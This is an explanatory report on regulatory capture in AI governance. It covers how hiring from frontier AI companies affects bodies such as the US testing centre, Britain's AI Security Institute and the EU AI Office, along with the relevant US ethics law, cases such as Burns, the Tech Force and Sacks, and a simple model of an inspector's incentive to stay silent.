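# Regulatory capture in AI governance: how hiring from AI companies can shape their oversight, and how audits can allow for it

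## What regulatory capture means, and who oversees AI companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads regulation to serve that industry at the public's expense. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, banks and power companies. In AI governance, the concern is largely about staffing. An overseer, meaning any body that writes, applies or checks rules for AI companies, needs staff who understand the most capable general-purpose models. Most people with that understanding work, or have worked, for the frontier developers that train such models. An overseer that refuses to hire them may not understand what it inspects, but those it hires bring friendships and habits of thought from the industry, and perhaps hopes of going back.

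### From Stigler to a two-part test

Most later writers on regulatory capture start from the version that the Chicago economist George Stigler set out in his 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers, while many economists at the time explained it as the state's remedy for market failures, provided for the public's good. Only the state may coerce people, and an industry profits when the state uses that power in its favour. Stigler claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

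Stigler listed four things an industry may want: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, rules that hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or promote complements, and fixed prices. Cash is usually not the first choice, because new firms would enter to share it. A barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms, and he noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because it isn't practical for anyone to study and vote on every such question, while the industry has a strong reason to pay attention.

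Part of Stigler's evidence came from state limits on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state capped truck size and weight, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had reason to want low caps. Stigler fitted an equation in which a state's weight limit depended on the number of trucks per 1,000 farm workers, the average length of a railway haul and the share of roads with a good surface. Limits were looser where farmers had many trucks, and where trucks threatened the railways less because rail hauls were long. The three variables accounted for about half of the variation between the 48 states in limits for four-wheeled trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheeled trucks.

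Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. They also think he overstated the power of business. Within a decade or so, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain under his theory. Citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, they add that Stigler's finding on truck weight limits has an innocent explanation. Thinly populated states have long rail hauls, but heavy trucks also endanger fewer people on their emptier roads, so a legislature acting only for the public might have set much the same limits. Similarly, an AI rule that suits AI companies might also serve the public, so the fit is a reason to look further but only weak evidence of capture.

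Later definitions are stricter. Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserve the word for cases where an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation is worse than it should be but still worth having. This distinction matters for auditing because an auditor who is somewhat too friendly may still be better than none.

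*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on this literature for a two-part test of regulatory capture. A policy outcome must be against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it through a particular mechanism. Neither a bad rule that officials arrived at without industry influence nor heavy lobbying that ends in a good rule counts as capture under this test.

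The first part is hard to apply. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but experts also named innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. An official who eases a testing requirement to speed up a product launch serves some of these goals and harms others, so whether that counts as capture depends partly on how one ranks them.

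People also disagree about whether capture would make rules stricter or weaker. In Stigler's account, established firms want strict rules that keep out newcomers, and most commentators on AI use "capture" in this sense. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, similarly argues that large technology companies will shape any AI-specific statute to their own advantage, and that legislators should mostly leave the field to general law. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. The two-part test covers both possibilities, as well as a good rule that an agency enforces badly, which is the form of capture most relevant to audits.

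### How influence travels

Information capture is influence that an industry gains by shaping the information an overseer depends on. It can lead even honest officials to the wrong answer. Companies can steer which questions reach the agenda, withhold or select facts, or give officials more material than they can assess. Withholding or selecting facts is easy in AI because a developer knows what went into its training data and what its internal tests found, while an outsider mostly knows what the developer chooses to release. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study pointed out that OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

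Cultural capture works through shared outlook, status and relationships, without any bargain. The legal scholar James Kwak described it in finance, where regulators came to identify with the industry they supervised. None of Wei and colleagues' interviewees saw this in AI, though in seven interviews experts worried about deference to technical expertise and famous executives. Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent fits cultural capture poorly. An official may find a former colleague's safety argument persuasive because she spent ten years in the same laboratory, even though nobody at the company tried to influence her.

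The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and its overseers, in either direction. Wei and colleagues classify it as an incentive, because an official who hopes for an industry job has a reason to please the industry. People who arrive from a company raise a somewhat different worry, about the loyalties and assumptions they bring, so the revolving door can also contribute to information capture and cultural capture. It is the channel outsiders can see most easily, because careers are often public and private conversations are not. That makes it easy to count job moves and to read too much into them.

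In mid-2026 the head of AI safety at the US government's AI testing centre was Paul Christiano, who had earlier led model alignment work at OpenAI, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news publication Transformer. His career establishes a tie to the industry, which is a possible mechanism for capture. Showing that capture happened would require a decision by the centre that was worse for the public than it should have been, and some reason to think the tie caused it. With a single official, there is rarely any way to know what someone without the tie would have decided, so the more convincing studies compare many officials. Transformer also reports that the centre has a reputation for some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, which is what a government would hope to get by hiring from AI companies. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation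 as unavoidable and desirable, because it gives regulators expertise and a view of what companies are doing.

### The overseers an AI company faces in late 2026

The US testing centre has had three names in three years. The Department of Commerce announced it in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he promised that safety standards imposed "under the guise of national security" would no longer limit innovators. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which he prefers, according to the White House's *Fact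 Sheet* (2026). By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the centre CAISSI. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the full name and repeats the June 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most writing about the centre still uses CAISI.

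CAISI evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with companies, and cannot require them to take part. The first agreements came in August 2024, when, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having renegotiated the earlier ones. Transformer reported that no company or federal agency is legally required to act on the centre's findings. The centre's tests apparently had little effect on the administration's decision to block two Anthropic models in 2026, in which White House officials and several business leaders had more say. A company that wants a more lenient decision might therefore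 achieve more by putting pressure on people other than the testers.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Later that month or soon after, according to Transformer, the bill's text would have raised the centre's funding to $20 million, the most House rules then allowed. The same article reported that the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The halt did not cover guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure the extra capability AI gives its users.

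It has become less clear who chooses the people at CAISI. The Commerce Secretary named the first director, as NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* shows, but in April 2026 the White House removed a new director within days. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly and that three of its senior staff were to move to the White House. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will be softened out of deference to the technology industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

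Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models without regulatory powers, but has a much larger budget than CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer counts $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of over $80 million. Transformer also says the institute has more influence inside government, partly because its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models have listed vulnerabilities the institute found. The institute is part of a government department and its staff are public employees, so they ultimately answer to a minister, not a company.

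The EU's AI Office is a regulator in the full sense. It is part of the European Commission, which hires its staff. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require documents from a provider of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, order the provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Because outside experts can carry out evaluations, their ties to industry matter as well as those of the Office's staff.

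Private evaluators and auditors hire whom they like, but the company decides what they can see, through a contract or an informal arrangement. Often the company also chooses and pays its auditor (an "auditee-pays" model). A US draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would change part of this by having CAISI license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess frontier developers, and requiring developers to engage one. According to Transformer, developers would not have to follow the IVO's recommendations.

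Finally, a developer may have an internal audit function, a department that checks whether the rest of the company follows its rules. Those rules include the safety framework, the written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from the developer's models. Internal auditors can often see more than any outsider, if the board backs them. But the company appoints them, pays them and decides whether to promote them, and they may have come from the business units they check, such as research or product. American policy relies heavily on this kind of self-checking. In September 2026, ABC News reports, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor the result.

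### Why AI is a hard case

Expertise on frontier models is concentrated in a few companies. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared the situation to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few credible experts who had no ties to the industry and would not look for a job there after government service. Dickinson, citing earlier legal scholarship, writes that agencies without the expertise to regulate emerging technologies have to turn to the industry's experts for guidance. Relying on general law instead of new statutes, as he prefers, would leave companies fewer rules to shape, but courts and governments would still need people who can test whether a particular model is dangerous.

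The problem is worse because AI overseers are hiring while they are still being set up. A recruit from industry who joins an established agency usually finds manuals, precedents and long-serving colleagues, but AI overseers are acquiring these at the same time as their staff. In late 2024 the Department of Commerce said that in a single year it had set up and staffed the AI Safety Institute, issued guidance, signed testing agreements with leading companies and finished testing one new model before its release. Two years later the centre was still drafting basic guidance and had no permanent director. These conditions make pre-staffing more likely, which means filling an overseer with people from the regulated industry before its rules and methods are settled. An early recruit may decide what counts as an adequate test, and inspectors who never worked for a developer may go on applying that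 decision for years.

CAISI's mandate also makes capture harder to identify. The centre is meant to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. If it treats a developer gently, the cause may be the revolving door or an elected administration's instruction to be helpful. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, and stricter hiring rules would affect only the first.

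The career of a hypothetical safety researcher shows where moving between AI companies and government could affect oversight. A government institute hires her from a frontier developer because it cannot find her skills elsewhere. She knows how such companies actually run their tests and has friends who still run them. In her first year, she helps write the institute's evaluation methods. In her second, she inspects several developers, perhaps including her old employer, and knows both where to look and whom she might embarrass. She may later return to industry with a good idea of what the institute checks and what it misses, and she may have been thinking about that job during the inspections.

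## How people from AI companies come to staff their overseers

Few people have trained or tested a frontier model, and the companies that employ them pay far more than governments do. Much of that pay is stock. Technology companies commonly grant restricted stock units, which become shares in instalments (they "vest") as long as the employee stays. According to Fortune (2026), Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large stock packages that can turn into cash within months, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could make a lot of money from public offerings that have been discussed. Someone who resigns usually forfeits whatever hasn't vested. Moving into government can therefore cost a researcher stock she earned through past work, as well as part of her salary.

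A US federal engineer at grade GS-14, a fairly senior rank, earns roughly $140,000 to $190,000 a year in Washington and gets no stock. CAISI's $10 million a year would cover about fifty salaries at the top of that range if it spent nothing on computing.

Public hiring is also slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* puts the ordinary federal process at about 100 days, and a security clearance typically takes another two to six months or more. An agency that advertises a post when a model comes out may be testing that model's successor by the time the recruit arrives. Earlier attempts to bring in technical people were small. The Biden administration's AI talent drive hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, took in 70 in 2024. AI companies already employ people with the skills, and borrowing a few dozen of them is quicker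 than training new people.

The US government caused part of the American shortage. The federal workforce lost 386,826 people in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*. The administration pushed out more than 20,000 technologists, as Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* reports. Few of them probably had experience with frontier models, so keeping them wouldn't have filled CAISI's posts. But the government would have had more people able to manage recruits from industry and question what they say.

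### What US law asks of a recruit

Three federal rules govern what somebody from an AI company may do once in government.

The best-known conflict-of-interest rule for federal employees is section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute. It forbids an employee to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects her financial interests. These include the interests of her spouse and minor children, any organisation that employs her, and any organisation with which she is negotiating or has an arrangement about a future job. A recruit who owns shares in an AI developer has to sell them, stand aside from matters that affect their value (recusal), or obtain a waiver. The official who appointed her may grant a waiver after finding the interest too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work.

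Section 209 of the same title bars outside pay for government service, to prevent officials from having divided loyalties. Both the payer and the recipient risk a fine or imprisonment.

The impartiality rule, section 2635.502 of the federal ethics regulations, applies even to a recruit who has sold all her shares in her former company. For a year after leaving, she should generally stay out of any matter in which that company is a party if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. Her agency can authorise her to take part if its need for her outweighs that concern.

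This last rule covers only matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract, an investigation or, probably, the testing of one developer's new model. It generally doesn't cover drafting a method that the agency will use on every developer. A former OpenAI researcher who has sold her stock might have to stay out of testing OpenAI's next model for a year, but on her first day she could start writing the procedure for testing all such models. For a young body like CAISI, the procedure may matter more. The US rules offer little protection against pre-staffing once the stock has been sold.

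### Four ways in

People from industry reach an overseer by four main routes, which differ in how far the recruit cuts her ties.

| Route | Who pays | Company stock | Where the person goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire | The overseer | Loses most unvested stock; sells the rest or stands aside | Stays, or takes another job, perhaps in industry |
| Leave of absence | The overseer, though the company may continue some benefits | Keeps it, and it goes on vesting | Usually back to the company |
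| Part-time adviser | The government or nobody; a company may go on paying | Often keeps it, with recusal or a waiver | Carries on in business throughout |
| Expert panel | Usually nobody | Usually keeps it | Never leaves the main job |

Permanent hires separate most fully from their former employers. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit before joining the US testing centre. Many people at private evaluators have made similar moves, including Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR. They no longer earn a salary or new shares that depend on a developer's success.

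### The Burns case

The most prominent attempt to hire an overseer directly from a frontier developer lasted less than a week. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him at Anthropic from December 2024.

Accounts differ on what happened next. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials there were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, and one source said that some senior figures had not heard about his selection in advance. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder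 account, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department selected someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Mitchell's article at first said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction withdrew that wording. The timing is fairly easy to reconcile, since a new director may well spend his first week on onboarding, but it is harder to reconcile the accounts of who made the decision and why.

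Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. If the Post's sources are right, the White House objected to Burns's tie to a company it disfavoured, rather than to the risk that Burns would be soft on AI developers. The usual conflict-of-interest remedy had apparently worked. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who has since joined OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Other researchers considering the same move now know that they could give up their stock and then lose the post.

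The replacement, Chris Fall, had no such tie. He came from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and had held senior posts at the Department of Energy and the Office of Naval Research. He resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither man led the centre long enough for anyone to compare how directors from industry and government treat developers.

### Managers on loan: the US Tech Force

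A leave of absence deliberately preserves an employee's tie to the company. The largest American programme of this kind is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, announced in December 2025. It aims to hire about 1,000 people a year for terms of one to two years. Most are engineers early in their careers, whom agencies can appoint under a special authority that lets them skip much of the ordinary hiring process. Experienced managers lead them, and OPM planned to draw most or all of those managers from partner companies.

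OPM listed 29 initial partners, including OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. Anthropic was not on the list. Partner companies can nominate their own employees, offer training and mentoring, and agree to consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards. An OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW in March 2026 that the programme was recruiting more than 100 managers from the companies. These managers take unpaid leave or resign, and the agencies where they work pay their government salaries. Those who take leave can normally return to their old jobs afterwards.

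Her unvested stock was the obstacle. If it kept vesting while she worked for the government, the company might be paying a federal employee, which section 209 forbids. If people like her had to give up their stock, few would join the government. OPM asked the Justice Department for an opinion, and the department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded on 3 March that she may generally keep hers.

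The reasoning turns on what the stock is for. Section 209 applies only where there is an "intentional, direct link" between the outside payment and the government work. The department looks for such a link by weighing six factors:

1. whether the agency and the company have substantial dealings;
2. whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf;
3. whether the company says it is paying for government service;
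4. whether the circumstances point to some other motive;
5. whether people outside government would get the same payment;
6. whether the company distributes it on a basis unrelated to government service.

OPM supplied a hypothetical "Company A", a large, diversified listed company. In December 2024, before anyone discussed government service, the company had granted an employee stock that would vest quarterly over three years, on the sole condition that she remain with the company. She would receive the same shares if she kept working there or took leave for another reason. The department concluded that the stock rewarded past work and encouraged her to stay with Company A, so it was not a payment for her time in government.

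However, the department warned that a new grant of stock during government service could create the forbidden link, as could a discretionary grant made close to when the company nominates the employee. It advised companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary grants. Benefits must also be equal across types of leave. If an employee on "civic leave" keeps her company health insurance for 13 months but a colleague on leave for another job does not, the difference could raise a problem under section 209.

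OPM had also told the department to assume that Tech Force members would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their home company. That assumption removed section 208 from the analysis and largely settled the second of the six factors, because a recused employee has little chance to influence the government for her employer. The department did not examine whether recusal would work in practice. OPM's description of the jobs also helped, since members would work at GS-14 level on "discrete technology projects" and would not make policy.

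Some of the other assumptions fit the programme poorly. OPM described the typical recruit as young, relatively inexperienced and on a standard pay package, but its spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would probably serve mainly the managers, who are more senior and have more stock at stake. The department also expressly left aside start-ups and the complicated packages that top executives receive. OpenAI, then privately held, is not an obvious match for Company A. Palantir and Anduril are not obvious matches either, because they do a great deal of government work and the department warned that the first factor could cause trouble where a federal contract makes up much of a company's revenue.

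OPM's director, Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defended the arrangement. Kupor (2026) wrote in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly anyone worth recruiting has deferred pay of this kind, and that stock vesting on its original terms is not payment for a later government job. He added that the opinion binds the whole executive branch and that OPM would use it for further exchange programmes. Speaking to Rogelberg, he did not dismiss the risk of conflicts but thought the benefits of mixed experience often justify "some modicum of risk". As a safeguard, he said, OPM would not let a former private-sector employee make procurement decisions.

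Ethics lawyers who spoke to Nextgov/FCW had several objections. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, saw the main danger in section 208. He said that advising the government on AI while owning AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his time, and he doubted that recusal would be easy. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own staff with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". She argued that if these people are better suited, they should leave their outside jobs first. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked where the loyalty of a person with two employers would lie.

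Kupor has the stronger argument about section 209, because a company that granted shares in 2024 under its usual policy was probably not buying a favour in 2026. But that argument concerns the company's motive, and Painter was worried about the employee's. The value of shares she earned two years ago still depends on what the government does today, whatever the company's reason for granting them. This probably has no effect on a manager who modernises a benefits database. But if she worked on AI policy, recusing herself from everything that affects Nvidia or OpenAI might leave very little she could work on.

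The same difficulty arose in 1979, when an agency asked the Office of Government Ethics about employees who had a right to return to their former organisations. In *Letter to an Agency Counsel dated August 17, 1979*, Wruble (1979) replied for the Office that such leave agreements count as arrangements about future employment under section 208, so an employee who worked on a matter involving her old organisation would, on the face of it, break the law. The agency had suggested that it was impractical to keep these employees off such matters. Wruble thought the financial interest might be remote enough to justify an exemption, but wanted the agency to test that claim through public rulemaking. He also pointed out that giving up the right to return would solve the problem, which is close to Brown's position.

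So far, the Tech Force has mostly focused on modernising government computer systems. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this work with CAISI's evaluation of frontier models, though it recommends adding evaluation to the programme. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is among the participating agencies. If managers on loan started testing models, Kupor's promise about procurement wouldn't cover that work. Neither would OPM's assurance that members stay out of policymaking, because testers can influence policy even if they don't make it.

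### Part-time advisers and expert panels

A "special government employee" is a temporary adviser who may serve up to 130 days a year and can keep an outside career. Section 209 exempts this group, so a company may keep paying an employee for days spent in government. The Justice Department's opinion mentions an exchange programme from the 1980s in which companies nominated executives for a year in government and continued to pay them.

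David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, was the best-known special government employee in AI policy. He advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency without government pay. Before starting, he and his firm sold more than $200 million in crypto-related holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025). He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. He and Craft Ventures still kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio.

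Two White House waivers let David Sacks work on policy that affected his investments. The first, dated 5 March 2025, dealt with crypto and covered "particular matters of general applicability", as quoted by The Lever, which means he could help write rules for the whole industry. The second covered AI, and sources disagree on its date. The New York Times, in *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), dates both waivers to March, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* puts the AI waiver in June.

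The case for the waivers was that Sacks's remaining holdings were "not so substantial" as to influence him. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee puts his private holdings in digital-asset companies at under 3.8% of his investment assets. But even a small share of a large fortune is a lot of money; 3.8% of $1 billion is $38 million. The Times noted that Sacks's public filings do not give the value of his remaining crypto and AI stakes, so outsiders can't judge the amount.

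Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at great cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict. The sales count strongly in his favour, since someone who wanted only to profit would be unlikely to start by selling. His appeal to the ethics office is weaker, because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver.

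The 130-day limit is supposed to keep such advisers temporary. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office asked Sacks in a letter how many days he had served and whether he had exceeded the limit. He left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports and recommendations for the president.

That move left him with the loosest kind of tie to government, since panel members meet only from time to time and keep their jobs. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. ABC News reports that by November 2026 Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from this council. The council can only advise,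 but its report may determine which risks officials take seriously, and most of the people writing it have money in the companies concerned.

### Recruitment in Britain and the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute has hired openly from frontier developers since it began as a government taskforce in 2023. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had previously worked at OpenAI. The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what a senior researcher can earn at a developer.

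The taskforce's first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic. When the government appointed him, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. Sacks, by contrast, was allowed to keep hundreds of AI-linked investments under a waiver. Hogarth's case shows that at least some investors will agree to sell their holdings to take a public role, but not how many would refuse.

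The EU's AI Office employs career officials and specialists on fixed contracts, and generally requires EU citizenship. This narrows the pool of candidates from frontier developers, most of which are American, but doesn't exclude the many Europeans who work for them. The AI Act is stricter about outside experts. The Commission selects a scientific panel to advise the Office, and its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, as must any experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. A panel like the American council, full of serving executives and investors, could not do this work in the EU. The Act does not specify whether a researcher who left a developer last month counts as independent.

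### From a hire to a rule

All of these moves are documented, but there is much less evidence that they changed a rule. Burns had no time to affect anything at CAISI. Nobody has tied a change in AI oversight to a Tech Force manager, and there is no public comparison of how the British institute's industry recruits and its other staff judge the same model.

Sacks comes closest, because he helped write the executive order Trump signed in December 2025, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. He had argued for the idea several times before Trump accepted it. This is good evidence that someone with investments in the industry shaped a rule the industry wanted.

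The order is weaker evidence that Sacks's investments, or even his appointment, made the difference. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the measure for months and might have succeeded without him. Supporters also gave a public reason for it, that fifty different sets of state rules would crush small companies. Whether the order harmed the public, as capture in the strict sense requires, depends largely on one's view of the state laws. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a fierce opponent of the order, told NPR that he objected mainly to Sacks's judgment, more than to his conflicts of interest. If Bannon is right, stricter rules about stock would have changed nothing, because an adviser with the same opinions and no investments would have written much the same text.

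Outsiders can learn very little about the conflicts of interest of less prominent recruits. Senior US officials file public reports of their finances, but a GS-14 employee's report, if she has to file one, is normally confidential. If a manager on loan from an AI company owned a large block of its stock, the public would not be able to tell whether she had recused herself from every relevant matter or from none.

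## What a recruit from the regulated company brings

A person who moves from an AI company to its overseer brings financial interests, knowledge, friendships and a way of looking at the problem. A financial disclosure form, public or not, covers only the financial interests. She can remove a financial interest in a day by selling her shares, but she keeps everything else, including the knowledge the overseer hired her for.

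### Knowledge, ties, outlook and interests

Some of what a recruit knows is technical and useful at any developer, such as how to elicit dangerous abilities that a casual test of a model would miss. The rest is institutional knowledge, which is knowledge of how the organisation works that outsiders can't get from its documents. For example, a safety framework may require a committee to approve each launch, and a former employee may know that the committee usually meets after the sales team has promised customers a date. She may also know which engineer keeps the results of failed tests. A patient overseer can find technical skill in universities and nonprofits, but institutional knowledge comes only from people who worked at the company, and it becomes outdated as the company reorganises. The economics site VoxEU gives inside knowledge of industry practice as one reason bank regulators may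 hire from banks.

A recruit from the regulated company has ties to former managers, friends and people she trained there. These ties can help an inspection, because an engineer who would send an official's question to the legal department may answer a friend's directly. They also make it harder for her to report a harsh finding, because that friend might lose a bonus or a job over it.

A recruit's outlook is harder to notice, both for her and for others. After several years in one company, she may take it for granted that two weeks is a normal time to test a model, or that a safeguard is good if it stops 99% of dangerous requests. Nobody asked her to believe these things, and she may be right.

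A recruit's financial interests include any stock she keeps, any right to return to the company, and the hope of a later job there. The hope of a job is the hardest to regulate, because the federal conflict-of-interest statute (18 U.S.C. § 208) does not apply until she starts negotiating. An inspector can spend years being agreeable to a company in the hope of a job without ever discussing one.

### Differences between business units

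What a recruit brings also depends on the business unit she worked in. No study seems to compare recruits by unit, so the contrasts below are inferences from what each job involves.

| Business unit | Knowledge that helps an overseer | How ties or outlook may mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Research | How the company trains models, and what the next ones may be able to do | Trusts results from colleagues she admires; may see safety procedures as paperwork |
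| Safety testing | How the tests work, where they fail and which results the company left out | May have to judge methods she designed and people she trained |
| Product | How deadlines change decisions, and what the company altered after testing | May think of delay as the main harm |
| Policy | What the company wants from officials and which commitments it resists | Has friends on both sides; may treat every rule as an opening offer |
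| Legal | How the company reads its duties and what it avoids writing down | May take compliance with the wording for safety; still owes her old client confidentiality |

The safety tester is the most useful recruit for an inspection and also the most awkward. If she designed her company's test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, she knows where the test is weak, but to call it inadequate she has to criticise her own work and perhaps the friends who still run it. Recusing her from her old employer's cases solves only part of this problem, because other developers may use much the same test. A product manager could not run the test, but might know that the company kept adjusting the model afterwards, so that customers got a version nobody had checked.

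A policy specialist adds less to an inspection because her skill is in persuading officials. If she goes back to the company, she will know a good deal about the officials she has just worked with. Recruits' financial interests probably vary more with seniority and joining date than with the unit they worked in, because early employees of a successful developer may hold far more stock than later ones who do the same work.

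### When silence pays

Economists have given the most precise account of how a recruit's interests could affect her reports. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) described a three-level chain: a principal who wants the truth, a supervisor who can observe it, and an agent whom the supervisor watches. In one example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and tells the factory owner how many pieces are faulty. If the worker cannot secretly reward the engineer, the owner can pay the engineer a flat wage, which leaves no reason to lie. If secret rewards are possible, the worker and the engineer do best by hiding faults and sharing the gain, and the engineer's reports become worthless if the owner has no other way to check quality.

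Such rewards are mostly non-monetary. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told managers little about their workshops. Long relationships make these coalitions easier to maintain. Tirole offers this as one explanation for why organizations use consulting firms and why civil servants move from post to post.

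In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) model a regulatory agency that sits between a company and Congress. The company knows its own costs. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence of them, which it can show to Congress or hide by claiming to have found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence. If Congress doesn't learn the costs, an efficient company can pass for an inefficient one and keep extra profit, so it has a reason to pay for the agency's silence.

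The same reasoning applies to an inspector who finds that an AI developer skipped a test its safety framework required. Suppose a report would cost the company L in fines, repairs and delay. The company would give up anything less than L to prevent the report, but only a fraction k of what it spends reaches the inspector as something she values. A bribe could put both sides in prison, a later job may mean paying her for work the company doesn't need, and an honest person would get little pleasure from either. The most she can gain by keeping quiet is therefore kL. If s is what she gains by reporting the breach instead of claiming to have found nothing, honest reporting requires

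s ≥ kL.

Laffont and Tirole write k as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the extra cost to the company of giving an official one dollar's worth of benefit.

If L is $100 million and k is 0.02, figures chosen only for illustration, the company would have to spend $50 for every dollar of benefit to the inspector. Even though this bribe would be inefficient, the required reward, kL, is $2 million, more than ten years' salary for a federal engineer at grade GS-14. Government agencies do not normally pay their staff that much for a single finding. Promotion and professional reputation also count towards s, and they may be enough if k is much smaller. At k = 0.001, the required reward falls to $100,000. If no offer would tempt an inspector, k is zero and an ordinary salary is enough. Nobody seems to have measured k for AI inspectors, so the formula can't be used to estimate how many would stay quiet.

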